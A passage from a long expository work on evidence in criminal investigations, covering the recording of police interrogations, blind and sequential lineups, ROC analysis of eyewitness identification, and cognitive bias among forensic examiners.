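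Written notes are not an adequate substitute for recordings. In a study of interviews with children who might have suffered abuse, the interviewers often left their own prompts out of notes that were supposed to be verbatim, and credited the children with the details. A 2017 experiment by Kassin and others found a similar problem in police reports. Experienced officers inspected a mock crime scene, each questioned two suspects, and then filed reports. The researchers secretly recorded all 32 sessions and found that the reports frequently left out or understated the pressure the officers had applied. Other people then read either a report or a transcript of the same session. Those who read the report saw less coercion and were more likely to think the suspect guilty, although every suspect was innocent.

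### How the rules spread

In England and Wales, the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 provided for a code of practice on tape-recording interviews. The code took effect in 1988 and made recording routine at police stations for all but minor offences. An officer seals a master copy in front of the suspect, which makes it hard for either side to claim later that somebody altered it. A separate code covers video recording.

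The police resisted at first, but Kassin and colleagues credit the recording requirement with transforming how officers interviewed suspects. In 1992 John Baldwin used the recordings to evaluate some 600 interviews for the Home Office. He found much more ineptitude than bullying, including officers who assumed guilt and repeated themselves until the suspect agreed. Police forces soon adopted a national training model called PEACE, which aims more to gather information than to secure a confession.

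Alaska's highest court took the lead in the United States in 1980, when it told police to record questioning in places of detention wherever feasible. It repeated the instruction in two later cases, but officers kept deciding for themselves when to record. Police arrested Donald Stephan and Malcolm Harris on unrelated charges, and both men confessed in rooms with a working recorder that officers had switched on for only part of the session. Stephan said that police had promised him leniency and ignored his request for a lawyer. Harris said that an officer had threatened him and kept questioning him after he claimed his right to silence. The officers denied these claims, and in both cases the trial judge believed them.

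In *Stephan v. State*, Justice Burke (1985) noted one officer's explanation that it was normal practice to get a statement "laid out in the desired manner" and then record it. The court held that an unexcused failure to record the whole of a custodial interrogation (the questioning of a suspect who is not free to leave) in a place of detention violates the state constitution. Burke's main concern was that officers, like everyone else, remember events in a way that favours themselves, and the court did not base the rule on police dishonesty.

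Minnesota's Supreme Court followed with its own recording requirement in *State v. Scales* (1994). The requirement also covers the Miranda warnings, in which American police must tell a suspect in custody about the rights to silence and to a lawyer. A ruling a year later, quoted by the Minnesota Court of Appeals (2014), requires police to record both the formal statement and what officers "euphemistically" call the pre-interview, when the lamp and the canal would have come up.

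In 2003, Illinois passed a statute requiring police to record interrogations in homicide cases, and in 2009 it extended the requirement to other serious felonies. In 2014, the US Justice Department adopted a presumption that federal agents will record interviews with suspects in custody between arrest and the first court appearance. Garrett (2024), in *Jurisdictions that Record Police Interrogations*, counted 30 states and the District of Columbia with some recording requirement, compared with nine states in 2010. Only eight of the 30 states covered all crimes. He lists California's requirement as limited to homicides.

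Hawaii was among the 30 because its police had a policy of recording in serious cases, but the case of Charles Zuffante shows that such a policy can fail to produce a recording. In 2021 officers found methamphetamine in his pocket and a much larger amount in his girlfriend's car. A detective questioned him the next day in a room fitted with a camera, but later said the equipment was not working. The detective took no notes and wrote his report a week later. At trial he testified that Zuffante had claimed all the drugs as his own, and Zuffante called out, "That's a lie." Zuffante then testified that he had never said this, and that he had admitted selling drugs, but only to protect his girlfriend. The jury convicted him and the judge sentenced him to 20 years.

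Hawaii's Supreme Court threw out Charles Zuffante's conviction in September 2025. In *State of Hawaiʻi vs. Charles Zuffante*, Justice Eddins (2025) reasoned that an unrecorded interrogation forces defendants to choose between leaving the officer's version unanswered and giving up their right not to testify. Police must now record all custodial questioning at a station, and questioning elsewhere when feasible. One justice dissented and another dissented in part. Eddins answered objections that the parties had not properly argued some of the constitutional points and that the court should have left the matter to committees and consultation. According to Bolts' *Hawaii Supreme Court Expands Rights of Defendants, and Once Again Rebukes SCOTUS*, Hawaii is the ninth state to require recording regardless of the crime.

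A recording would have settled what Zuffante said, but not whether his admission about selling drugs was true or a lie to protect somebody else.

### When the police fail to record

Jurisdictions differ most in what happens to a statement that the police should have recorded and didn't.

| Jurisdiction | What happens to the unrecorded statement |
|---|---|
| Alaska | The judge excludes it unless the prosecution shows that recording was not feasible |
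| Hawaii | The judge excludes it; the prosecution can plead infeasibility only for questioning outside a station |
| Minnesota | The judge must exclude it if the violation was "substantial" |
| Illinois | The law presumes it inadmissible, but the prosecution can show that it was voluntary and reliable |
| Massachusetts | If the defence asks, the judge tells jurors to weigh it with great caution |
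| England and Wales | The judge may exclude it if using it would be unfair |
| US federal agencies | The 2014 policy gives the defendant no remedy |

Alaska's experience is the best argument for excluding unrecorded confessions. For five years police there had a duty to record interrogations but faced no fixed penalty for failing to, and the officers who questioned Stephan and Harris offered no satisfactory excuse for disregarding it. But exclusion keeps out true confessions along with false ones, so it raises caution, in the terms of the first section. Burke answered that courts will seldom lose reliable confessions once police routinely comply.

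The exceptions further limit how much evidence prosecutors lose. Alaska courts admit whatever police recorded before the recording stopped, and they admit an unrecorded statement if nobody testifies that it is inaccurate or that police obtained it improperly. Schwartzberg explains in *Hawaii Supreme Court Announces State Constitution Requires Law Enforcement to Record All* that judges in Hawaii exclude the unrecorded statement but not the evidence it led to. If a suspect in an unrecorded interview tells police where he hid a gun, prosecutors can still use the gun. Like the body in Manuel's case, the gun is something police could not have supplied.

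Minnesota's test leaves more to the judge. Police arrested Xiong Chang after finding a sawn-off shotgun under his mattress. Twenty-seven minutes into a taped interview, he asked the officer to turn the recorder off so that he could talk. The officer stopped it for five minutes and later testified about what Chang had said. Judge Amundson of the state's Court of Appeals upheld the decision to admit the testimony. The tape had captured Chang's request, which explained the gap, but the account of what he said during it depended on the officer's word. Another Minnesota court excused an officer who had pressed "record" without noticing that the power was off.

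Presumptions against admitting unrecorded confessions can place quite different demands on the police. Illinois prosecutors have to defend the confession itself. A New Hampshire bill, *HB 1236* (2026), proposed admitting an otherwise admissible statement if officers justify the lack of a recording, but they can have a good reason for not recording, such as a broken camera, even when the confession is contaminated. The Massachusetts jury instruction, from *Commonwealth v. DiGiambattista* (2004), allows more evidence to be admitted but relies on jurors to discount a confession they have already heard.

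### Police objections

The most common objection is that suspects will stop talking if they know about the camera. The Alaska court gave this little weight, since suspects have a right not to talk. Kassin and others tested the claim in 2019 with a small city police department, randomly choosing which of 122 real suspects to tell about the recording. None of the suspects they told refused to continue. Those suspects talked as much as the others, and they waived their rights and made admissions about as often. The two groups' case outcomes were also similar 14 months later.

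Random assignment makes this good evidence, but the sample is small. If about 60 suspects learned of the camera, zero refusals is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 5%. Chang's request shows that such suspects exist.

Some officers also worry that jurors will dislike what they see, and a mock-crime experiment that Kassin's team published in 2014 suggests that officers anticipate this reaction. Sixty-one investigators from a mid-sized city department examined a staged crime scene and questioned a man who had been randomly assigned to commit the mock crime or not. The researchers recorded every session but told only half of the investigators. Those who knew were less likely to use minimization, which is playing down the seriousness of the crime in a way that hints at lenient treatment. The suspects also thought that these investigators tried less hard to get a confession. The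 investigators who knew about the camera were also better at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones, which the team had not predicted. However, the mock suspects faced no prison sentence, and the unpredicted result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

Departments that have adopted recording mostly like it. In interviews with more than 465 police and sheriff's departments, most said that it had not been costly or kept suspects from talking. Detectives could concentrate on the suspect instead of on their notes, and they sometimes caught incriminating remarks on replay. Many of these departments had chosen to record, so they were probably well disposed to it already. But opinion also shifted in Minnesota, where recording was compulsory. NACDL's *Minnesota*, a page compiled by the American association of criminal defence lawyers, reproduces a 2009 opinion by Justice Paul Anderson,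 who recalled scepticism when *Scales* came out. He wrote that very few valid challenges to Miranda warnings by then reached the court, and that the recording was often some of the best evidence against the defendant.

None of this evidence measures whether recording leads fewer innocent people to confess. Garrett points out that police had not fully recorded any of the false confessions in the DNA exonerations he studied. But many of those interrogations took place when few American departments recorded interrogations in full, so this would probably be true even if recording did not prevent false confessions.

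### What a recording misses

Most American recording rules apply only once a suspect is in custody, and the police largely control when that happens. A Minnesota officer interviewed Douglas Conger at a police station without arresting him or recording the interview, and later testified that Conger had incriminated himself. The state's Supreme Court acknowledged in 2002 that police could delay custody to avoid the rule, but it declined to extend *Scales* to interviews outside custody. It is also hard to tell when custody begins. In experiments, people playing suspects felt less free to leave than observers thought they were, and a later survey found that police and judges overestimate that freedom compared with laypeople. Kassin and colleagues therefore want the rule to cover interviews outside custody too. The Massachusetts instruction already covers any unrecorded interrogation at a police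 station, so it would have applied to Conger's interview.

The camera angle also affects how viewers judge an interrogation. Daniel Lassiter and his colleagues filmed mock interrogations from three angles, showing the suspect, the interrogator or both. People who saw only the suspect judged the same questioning less coercive than people who focused on the interrogator. Viewers tend to see whoever fills the screen as the cause of what happens, so a suspect shown alone seems to be speaking voluntarily. Trial judges had the same bias. Showing both people equally reduces it, and many recording rooms could do this by moving a camera.

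Interrogations are harder to record outside the station. Hawaii's court relied on body cameras to make recording feasible there, but a camera on an officer's chest films the suspect and not the officer. This angle biases judgments about whether police pressured the suspect more than judgments about whether they supplied details of the crime, because viewers can still hear who mentioned a detail first.

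A recording is of little use if nobody plays it. Most defendants plead guilty, and a defence lawyer with many clients may not have time for ten hours of video. English lawyers have often worked from police summaries instead. Baldwin and Julie Bedward checked a sample of these in the early 1990s and judged many to be poor. A lawyer who reads only the summary is again relying on the police account of the interview. Judges can also miss what is on a recording. In *State v. Chavarria-Cruz* (2010), a murder defendant said the tape had recorded him asking for a lawyer. Two Minnesota courts rejected his claim, but the state's Supreme Court found that the request was clearly audible, as the detective conceded after listening, and ordered a new trial.

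Sometimes a judge or jury sees the pressure put on a suspect and still believes the confession. In 1997, police in Idaho Falls recorded their repeated interrogations and polygraph tests of Christopher Tapp about the killing of Angie Dodge. The jury believed his confession and convicted him, even though DNA from the scene was not his. He spent about 20 years in prison, and investigators later matched the DNA to another man, who confessed. In mock-jury studies, too, people often fail to discount a confession even when they know about conditions that make false ones more likely.

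People are also poor at telling whether a confession is true by watching it. In one experiment that Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) describe, observers watched taped interviews of people who had or had not committed a mock crime and could not reliably tell true denials from false ones. Their own study used confessions by prison inmates, half true and half made up for the research. College students judged these somewhat more accurately than police investigators did, although the investigators were more confident. Participants who only heard the confessions were more accurate than those who watched them on video.

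## Blind lineups and the dispute over showing faces one at a time

An officer can give the answer to a witness as easily as to a suspect, and at a lineup the answer is just the suspect's number. Many known wrongful convictions began at a lineup. *Toward a more comprehensive modeling of sequential lineups* (Kellen and McAdoo, 2022) reports that the Innocence Project, an American organisation that works to free innocent prisoners, had cleared 232 people, and that 63% of those cases involved a mistaken identification from a lineup. The National Registry's figure for exonerations in 2024 is much lower, at 26%. The Innocence Project has relied heavily on DNA, which probably skews its cases towards crimes by strangers, where identity is most often in dispute.

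Police use a lineup to test their suspicion of a particular person. They place the suspect among fillers who fit the witness's description of the culprit. In the United States, the usual lineup is six photographs, one of the suspect and five of fillers. *Designing police lineups to maximize memory performance*, by Seale-Carlisle, Wetmore and colleagues, describes the procedure in England and Wales, where the witness watches nine short videos of people turning their heads from side to side and sees the whole set twice before answering. The code of practice there asks for fillers who "resemble the suspect in age, general appearance, and position in life".

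The officer should tell the witness that the culprit may not be in the lineup. The witness then picks the suspect, a filler or nobody, and the officer should ask how sure she is.

Fillers protect an innocent suspect by giving a guessing witness other people to choose. If the suspect doesn't stand out in a six-person lineup, a witness who remembers nothing but insists on choosing someone has a one-in-six chance of picking him. Picking a filler puts nobody at risk, so researchers compare procedures mainly on how often witnesses pick a guilty suspect (correct identifications) and how often they pick an innocent one (false identifications).

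### How an officer can steer a witness

Suppose the suspect is number 5 and the officer running the lineup knows it. The witness says it could be 2 or 5. If the officer stays silent, she may pick either or neither. But he might ask her to say more about number 5, or tell her to take her time just after she has leaned towards number 2. Either would show her which answer he expects, and quite possibly neither of them would notice. Her statement will record that she picked number 5, but the hint won't show, just as the officer's remark about the divers didn't show in the night watchman's case.

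Witnesses defer to what they think the police know, as the staged-theft experiment in the first section showed. The researchers told witnesses outright who had supposedly confessed, so a hint would presumably sway fewer people.

Steering weakens the evidence just as copying does. If an officer's hints persuade one in four of the witnesses who would otherwise have picked a filler or nobody to pick the suspect, the example witnesses from the corroboration section pick a guilty suspect 70 times in 100 instead of 60, and an innocent one 36 times instead of 15. The court also counts the police's suspicion twice, once in the evidence that made them suspect the man and again in the witness's choice.

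Blind administration prevents such hints. A department too small to spare an officer who doesn't know who the suspect is can have a computer show the photographs in random order while the officer sits where he can't see the screen.

Removing the hints should lower both correct and false identifications, and experiments suggest that it does. In 2012, Steven Clark reviewed four recommended reforms: blind administration, warning the witness that the culprit may be absent, choosing fillers who match the description, and showing faces one at a time. Mickes, Flowe and Wixted report in *Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis of Eyewitness Memory*, published the same year, that Clark found the reforms reduced false identifications but tended to reduce correct ones too, which he considered a real drawback.

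Steering differs from a lack of caution, although this pattern looks like the effect of extra caution alone. In the example, steering led witnesses to pick ten more guilty suspects, but their memories played no part in those extra picks. In the bell-curve model from the first section, witnesses who get no hints but are willing to choose on a weaker memory pick about 83 of every 100 guilty suspects when they pick 36 of every 100 innocent ones. Steered witnesses pick only 70 guilty suspects at that same rate of innocent picks.

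On these assumptions, blind administration makes witnesses better at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones, as well as more cautious. The gain would be smaller if hints worked mainly on witnesses who already half recognised the suspect, because the officer would then be drawing out some real memory. Clark's pattern fits either possibility, since both figures would fall in each case. Even so, a hint makes the witness's evidence depend on what the police believe, and a jury that hears only about her choice cannot allow for that.

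Blind administration can't correct a lineup in which only one person fits the description, and it doesn't stop a detective from talking to the witness beforehand.

### Judging one face at a time

In 1984, the American psychologist Gary Wells argued that a witness who sees all the faces together tends to make a relative judgment, picking whoever looks most like the culprit compared with the rest. Someone always looks most like the culprit, even when the culprit isn't in the lineup. In an absolute judgment, she compares each face only with her memory and picks nobody if none matches well enough.

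Lindsay and Wells designed the sequential lineup in 1985 to encourage absolute judgments. The witness sees one face at a time and says yes or no to each before seeing the next. In most experiments, the lineup stops at the first yes. The older format, which shows all the faces together, is called the simultaneous lineup.

*Theoretical vs. empirical discriminability* (Wixted and Mickes, 2018) gives Lindsay and Wells's original results. Witnesses picked the culprit 57% of the time and an innocent suspect 42% of the time with a simultaneous lineup, compared with 50% and 17% with a sequential one. Lindsay and Wells had made the test hard by choosing an innocent suspect who closely resembled the culprit. If half of all suspects are guilty, a suspect picked from the simultaneous lineup is guilty about 58% of the time, compared with about 75% for the sequential one.

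Many others repeated the comparison, and Steblay, Dysart and Wells reviewed 72 such tests in 2011. In the published studies of adults that tested both guilty and innocent suspects under both formats, simultaneous lineups averaged 52% correct and 28% false identifications, while sequential lineups averaged 44% correct and 15% false.

Eyewitness researchers usually summed up such results with the diagnosticity ratio, the likelihood ratio of a suspect identification. Here the ratio was 1.9 for the simultaneous lineup and 2.9 for the sequential, and Steblay and her co-authors concluded that the sequential lineup was better. They accepted that it might also make witnesses more cautious.

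The research changed police practice. By 2013, about 30% of American law enforcement agencies had adopted the sequential lineup, as a replacement or as an option, and police in Canada and the United Kingdom used forms of it too.

### Why the ratio can rise when nothing has improved

The invented figures in the first section showed that a likelihood ratio can rise through caution alone. Mickes and colleagues found the same effect in data that Brewer and Wells published in 2006. Witnesses to a simulated theft viewed eight-person simultaneous lineups, 600 with the thief and 600 without, and said how confident they were in any choice. The table shows the results when police count only choices at or above a given confidence level.

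| Choices counted | Thief identified | Innocent suspect identified | Diagnosticity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37.0% | 4.1% | 9.0 |
| At least 50% confident | 32.0% | 3.0% | 10.7 |
| At least 70% confident | 23.7% | 1.5% | 16.0 |
| At least 90% confident | 9.0% | 0.2% | 43.2 |

Every row uses the same witnesses and lineups. Brewer and Wells did not designate an innocent suspect, so the third column divides the wrong choices from lineups without the thief by eight, the number of faces in each. The last row's ratio is nearly five times as good as the first row's, but the last row misses 91 thieves in 100.

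The rows are points on an ROC curve, running from the strictest rule at the bottom left to the loosest at the upper right. Doctors have long compared scans, such as film and digital mammograms, this way. If a new lineup format only makes witnesses more cautious, its results will lie further down the same curve. If it helps them tell guilty from innocent, its whole curve will lie higher, with more correct identifications at every rate of false ones. Researchers usually compare the areas under the two curves up to the same false identification rate.

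One pair of figures for each format can't show which of these has happened. Mickes and colleagues drew three sets of curves through the averages from the 2011 review, and all three fitted the two points equally well. The sequential curve was higher in one set, the simultaneous curve was higher in another, and both formats shared a curve in the third.

They also worked through an example from their own online experiment, in which people watched a video of a man stealing a laptop. The example assumes that witnesses to a simultaneous lineup choose somebody if they are at least 10% confident, but that the sequential format raises this threshold to 60%. For 1,000 guilty and 1,000 innocent suspects, the experiment's figures give the following results.

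| Format and rule | Guilty suspects identified | Innocent suspects identified | Diagnosticity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous, at least 10% confident | 530 | 98 | 5.4 |
| Sequential, at least 60% confident | 359 | 56 | 6.4 |
| Simultaneous, at least 70% confident | 432 | 57 | 7.6 |

A department could keep the simultaneous lineup, ignore hesitant choices, and protect almost exactly as many innocent people as it would with sequential lineups, while identifying 73 more guilty ones (third row). A department comparing only the top two rows might well switch to sequential lineups, because it would see a higher ratio and 42 fewer false identifications.

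The different confidence rules are hypothetical. When Mickes and colleagues counted every choice, the sequential ratio was 4.7, lower than the simultaneous ratio. The overall difference between the two curves in this experiment was also small enough to be due to chance, so the figure of 73 is more useful as an illustration of the reasoning than as a measure of the advantage.

Jurors can still use the ratio to judge how much weight to give a witness's choice of the defendant, but a police force choosing between lineup formats needs the curves.

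### What the newer experiments found

Mickes and colleagues used the laptop video in three experiments. Among 598 students in a laboratory, the simultaneous curve was significantly higher. Among 631 people online, it was slightly higher, but the gap could have been chance. In the third experiment, with 556 people, the lineups without the thief included an innocent look-alike, created by altering the thief's photograph. The two formats performed about equally, although supporters of the sequential lineup had thought it might be especially useful against look-alikes.

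The look-alike made far more difference than the format. In the first online experiment, witnesses who viewed simultaneous lineups chose an innocent suspect about 10% of the time, rising to 26% with the look-alike. The diagnosticity ratio fell from 5.4 to 1.9. The same problem can arise in real cases when police find a suspect because he resembles a sketch or a blurred security image, since a witness may then recognise only the resemblance.

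Seale-Carlisle and colleagues ran a much larger set of experiments, with over 14,000 participants. They wanted to know why an earlier study had found the English video lineup worse than the American photo lineup, so they changed one feature at a time. Photographs did about as well as videos. The number of times witnesses went through the lineup made no clear difference, and neither did using nine people instead of six. Only whether the faces appeared together or one at a time mattered, and they recommended simultaneous lineups if the results replicated.

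Only two of the five experiments compared simultaneous with sequential lineups, and they had about 3,600 people between them after exclusions, so the total of 14,000 exaggerates the evidence on this question. In the first, 27% of witnesses identified the culprit from a simultaneous lineup and 20% from a sequential one, with false identifications at 7% and 8%. The difference between the curves was statistically significant. In the second, which used a new crime video and new faces, the correct rates were 40% and 35%, and the false rates were both 7%. The simultaneous curve was again higher, but not significantly. Together, the results suggest a modest advantage for simultaneous lineups over this kind of sequential lineup, in which witnesses saw everyone twice before choosing.

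In 2014, Wixted and Mickes had proposed a reason for such an advantage. If every man in a lineup has brown hair, a witness who sees them together can tell that hair color is no help and concentrate on features that differ, such as the shape of the eyes. When the faces appear one by one, she can only learn this gradually. On this theory, comparing faces is useful, whereas Wells had regarded it as the source of the problem.

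A 2020 experiment by Colloff and Wixted tested more directly whether comparing faces helps witnesses. Some witnesses judged a suspect's face alone, while others judged it surrounded by five similar faces that they were not allowed to choose. Both groups answered the same yes-or-no question about one person, but those who could compare faces were better at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones.

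### Memory or procedure

Wells and other critics replied that the area under an ROC curve depends on how a lineup works as well as on how good the witnesses' memories are, so a larger area may not mean better memory. Suppose the culprit is fifth in a sequential lineup and a witness who remembers him well is also quick to say yes. She may choose the second face, which ends the lineup before she sees him. A correct identification is lost because of the format, even though her memory is no worse than that of a witness who saw all the faces together.

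In *Do sequential lineups impair underlying discriminability?* (2020), Kaesler, Dunn and colleagues tried to measure witnesses' memory separately from their readiness to choose a face. They built a statistical model of each lineup format that included its rules, such as stopping at the first yes. They used the models to estimate how much better, on average, the culprit's face matches the witness's memory than an innocent face does, and how strong a match the witness needs before she chooses.

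They fitted the models to the older experiments and to a new one, in which 589 people watched a short video of a woman, chosen at random from a pool of 16, and then saw either a simultaneous or a sequential lineup. When she was in the lineup, 71% of witnesses picked her from a simultaneous lineup and 58% from a sequential one. When she was absent, 57% and 43% picked somebody, or 9.5% and 7.2% for any one innocent person. The diagnosticity ratio is 7.5 for the simultaneous lineup and 8.1 for the sequential one. But the estimated distance between culprit and innocent was almost the same, at 1.83 and 1.89. The sequential lineup had the better ratio here because witnesses who saw the faces one at a time were more cautious and needed a stronger match before choosing.

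Kaesler and colleagues then analysed eight later studies with 6,453 participants. Simultaneous lineups had a somewhat larger distance, 1.23 against 1.02, but the difference was not statistically significant. This time they found no extra caution in the sequential lineups. Across all the data, from 10,913 people, the average difference was 0.09 in favour of simultaneous lineups. They concluded that any advantage in memory was close to zero, although they couldn't rule out a small one. They suggested that comparing faces might help witnesses while something else about the simultaneous format, such as having more people to choose from at once, hindered them.

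Their result and the ROC results can both be right. Their own simulations show that two formats can draw on equally good memories and still produce different curves, with simultaneous lineups producing the better one. Wixted and Mickes, who are parties to the dispute, argue that police should then choose a format by the curves, because they need to tell guilty people from innocent ones regardless of whether errors come from the witness's memory or the rules of the lineup. In their view, estimates of memory matter for testing theories, which may lead to better lineups later.

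This argument is convincing if the curve describes what would happen if witnesses became more or less cautious, but for a sequential lineup it may not. Researchers usually draw the curve from confidence ratings given after a choice, but a witness who is more willing to choose from the start will also stop the lineup sooner. Kellen and McAdoo explain that as witnesses become readier to say yes, correct identifications can rise and then fall, so the true curve bends back on itself. They add that pooling ratings from different positions in the lineup distorts the comparison, and they fault Kaesler and colleagues for leaving out the order of the witness's answers. For example, a witness who has rejected a face that looked quite familiar may demand a better match from the next one.

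A committee of the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, endorsed ROC analysis in 2014 as an improvement on earlier methods, but critics continued to dispute what the curves measure. Among the ROC comparisons that Seale-Carlisle and colleagues reviewed, only one favoured the sequential lineup, and several favoured the simultaneous one. Departments that use simultaneous lineups therefore have no good reason to switch to sequential ones for better discrimination. Those that use sequential lineups would probably gain little by switching, perhaps identifying a few more guilty suspects. Poor fillers are a greater danger to innocent people than the choice of format.

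### Lineups in real investigations

In nearly all of these experiments a computer ran the lineup, so they can't show how the format interacts with an officer who knows which person is the suspect. When the faces come one at a time, such an officer knows when the witness is looking at the suspect, and a pause or a change of tone at that moment would single him out. If the witness saw all six faces at once, the officer would have to indicate which one he meant. A department that adopts sequential lineups without blind administration could therefore make it easier for officers to steer witnesses.

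Seale-Carlisle and colleagues cite two studies of police departments in which the data favoured simultaneous lineups. The researchers had to estimate indirectly how well witnesses distinguished guilty from innocent suspects, without the ROC analysis possible in a laboratory. Such estimates are weaker evidence than a direct count, but it is reassuring that they agree with most of the recent experiments.

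A department also can't tell which change made the difference if its field trial compares old lineups, which were simultaneous and run by the detective on the case, with new ones that are both sequential and blind. If witnesses pick the suspect less often under the new system, the sequential display may have made them more cautious, or they may have lost the detective's hints. Some of the old picks may have been right only because the detective suspected the right person and steered the witness toward that choice.

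### Confidence at the first test

Researchers once thought a witness's confidence was almost worthless as a guide to accuracy. In 1984, Wells and Murray reviewed the research, found a correlation of only 0.07 between the two, and called the relationship "functionally useless" in realistic settings. A 1987 review found a correlation of 0.25. In 1996, Juslin, Olsson and Winman pointed out that correlation is the wrong way to measure the relationship.

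The correlation between witnesses' confidence and their accuracy can be weak even when the two match exactly. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 witnesses each choose somebody from a lineup. Ten say they are 100% sure, and all ten are right. Eighty say they are 80% sure, and 64 are right. The other ten say 60%, and six are right. The correlation is just 0.22 because most of the witnesses reported the same confidence, which limits the correlation. When researchers instead checked how often witnesses were right at each level of confidence, they found a strong relationship for those who had picked somebody and a noticeably weaker one for those who had rejected the whole lineup.

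This is why the figures in the table of thief identifications change so much from top to bottom. Seale-Carlisle and colleagues likewise found that confident witnesses were more often right than hesitant ones, and they want every police force to collect a confidence rating. A rating also helps the police judge when to be cautious. Wixted and Mickes suggest that a hesitant identification might justify investigating a suspect further, perhaps through a search warrant, but that prosecutors should demand much more before charging him mainly on a witness's word. A procedure that discourages hesitant witnesses from choosing anybody deprives the police of that lead.

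However, the accuracy of highly confident witnesses varies. Laboratory witnesses who are very sure are usually right more than 95% of the time, according to Seale-Carlisle and colleagues, but the figure was noticeably lower in their first four experiments. They thought some of the fillers might have looked too much like the culprit. The look-alike experiment by Mickes and colleagues is more worrying. Among witnesses shown the simultaneous lineup, those who were 100% confident picked the thief 12.6% of the time when he was there and the innocent look-alike 6.4% of the time when he wasn't. That ratio of about 2 is hardly better than the 1.9 for all choices regardless of confidence. Each percentage represents only a few people, so the ratio is uncertain, but it makes sense that a witness would be sincerely certain about a face that closely matches her memory.

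The strong relationship holds for confidence at the first identification. By the time of the trial, the witness has seen the suspect's face in the lineup as well as, perhaps, at the crime, so when she points to him in court she may be remembering the photograph. She has probably also learned that the police charged the man she picked. Her identification at trial is nearly a copy of the earlier one, with *c* near 1 in the terms of the corroboration table, but she may be far more certain of it. If an officer wrote down at the lineup that she was 40% sure and she tells the jury that she will never forget that face, the 40% is the better guide to what she remembered.

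## Keeping forensic examiners from knowing the police theory

Detectives can influence a laboratory as easily as they can influence a witness, because somebody has to tell the laboratory what to test. A request to examine a fingerprint may include the suspect's name and the fact that he has a criminal record or has confessed. Fingerprint examiners learn about a suspect's criminal history more than 40% of the time, according to a study cited in *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025).

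A fingerprint from a crime scene is usually smudged and incomplete. The examiner marks the places where a ridge ends or splits, looks for the same features in the suspect's inked prints, and judges whether one finger made both. That judgment depends heavily on small decisions, such as whether a faint break is the end of a ridge or a speck of dirt. An examiner who expects a match can resolve each doubt in favour of one without noticing. Itiel Dror, a cognitive psychologist, argues that this happens to honest and experienced examiners too, because expectations shape what people see. Seeing the suspect's inked print can bias an examiner just as knowing about a confession can, because the print shows which features to look for in the smudge.

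When the police theory influences an examiner, the match she reports is weaker evidence, just as a witness's choice at a lineup is weaker evidence after an officer's hints. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an examiner who knows nothing about the case reports a match for 60 in 100 difficult prints that the suspect left and 2 in 100 that somebody else left. Her match is then 30 times as likely if the suspect left the print, which is a likelihood ratio of 30. If news of a confession persuades her to report a match in a tenth of the cases where she otherwise wouldn't, the ratio falls to about 5.

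### Experiments on working examiners

In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. Dror, Charlton and Péron used this error in an experiment, described in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (2006). They gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the same expert had declared a match in past casework, but presented it as the mistaken Madrid pair. They told the experts to ignore the background and judge only the prints. The British Psychological Society reported that one expert still saw a match, three now said the prints didn't match, and one couldn't decide.

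Few examiners work on a case that notorious, so Dror and David Charlton, a fingerprint examiner, tested the effect of everyday case information in a second experiment that year. They gave each of six experts eight pairs of prints from that expert's old cases. Half the pairs came with no case information. With the other half, the experts read something that contradicted their earlier decision, such as that the suspect had confessed or had been in custody at the time of the crime.

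| Earlier decision | Information given | Comparisons | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | None | 12 | 1 |
| Match | Suggested no match | 12 | 4 |
| No match | None | 12 | 1 |
| No match | Suggested a match | 12 | 0 |

This experiment doesn't show that a confession can produce a false match, though researchers often cite it as proof. All four changes under misleading information went in the suspect's favour, and the only expert who changed a "no match" to a match had received no case information. The experiment doesn't rule the danger out either, since zero changes in 12 comparisons is compatible with a true rate of about one in five. The difference between four changes in 24 comparisons with case information and two in 24 without it could also be chance. The two changes without case information show that an examiner can contradict her own earlier conclusion even when she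 has been told nothing about the case.

DNA has a better reputation, but a sample that mixes several people's DNA also leaves room for judgment. Dror and Hampikian tested this in *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation* (2011), using data from a gang rape case in Georgia. One of the attackers had named others in return for a lighter sentence, and state law required corroboration of his testimony. The original analysts concluded that one of the men he had named "cannot be excluded" as a source of the DNA. Dror and Hampikian gave the same data to 17 analysts at an accredited government laboratory, with the technical details but no information about the crime or the plea deal. Twelve excluded the man, four found the data inconclusive, and only one agreed with the original analysts.

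If the accomplice's story influenced the original DNA reading, that reading was not independent support for his story. The experiment can't show whether it did, because Dror and Hampikian did not randomly assign analysts to hear the story or not, and the original analysts may have had different training or habits. *NIST interlaboratory studies involving DNA mixtures (MIX13)*, which analyses a 2013 exercise across American and Canadian laboratories, found that interpretations of mixtures varied widely even within one laboratory. The 17 analysts disagreed while following the same guidelines, so shielding analysts from the story would not make their answers uniform.

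A newer experiment, *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, did use random assignment. Participants compared an unknown criminal's face with three possible matches, all innocent, and read that one of them, chosen at random, had committed similar crimes before. They picked that person more often than the others. The simulation found an error that the fingerprint experiment didn't, but it can't show how often working examiners make it. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review by Cooper and Meterko that found 29 studies showing confirmation bias, across 14 forensic disciplines. Those studies are good evidence that examiners are vulnerable, but they don't measure how many real cases go wrong.

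### Examining the trace first

In 2008, the biologist Dan Krane and ten colleagues proposed sequential unmasking for DNA work, in which analysts write down their conclusions about the crime-scene sample before they look at anybody's reference sample. Krane has called this "a controversial idea" in his slides. In 2015, Dror, Krane and others extended the method to other kinds of comparison under the name linear sequential unmasking, and added a limit on what examiners may revise after seeing the suspect's sample. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* quotes their aim as a "balanced restriction" on these revisions.

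In the night watchman's case, the suspect has signed a confession, and the police have lifted a smudged fingerprint from the glass of the office door. They send it to the laboratory with the suspect's inked prints and a note that he has confessed.

1. A case manager, who does not examine the print, opens the file. She passes on the lifted print and the fact that it came from glass, which affects how a print smears. She holds back the note about the confession and the suspect's prints.
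2. The examiner marks 11 features in the smudge. She records that she is sure of seven and doubtful about four, and that the print is clear enough to compare. The laboratory locks this record.
3. The case manager releases the suspect's prints. Six of the seven sure features correspond, and so do three of the four doubtful ones. One feature that the examiner was sure of, a ridge ending, has no counterpart in the suspect's finger.
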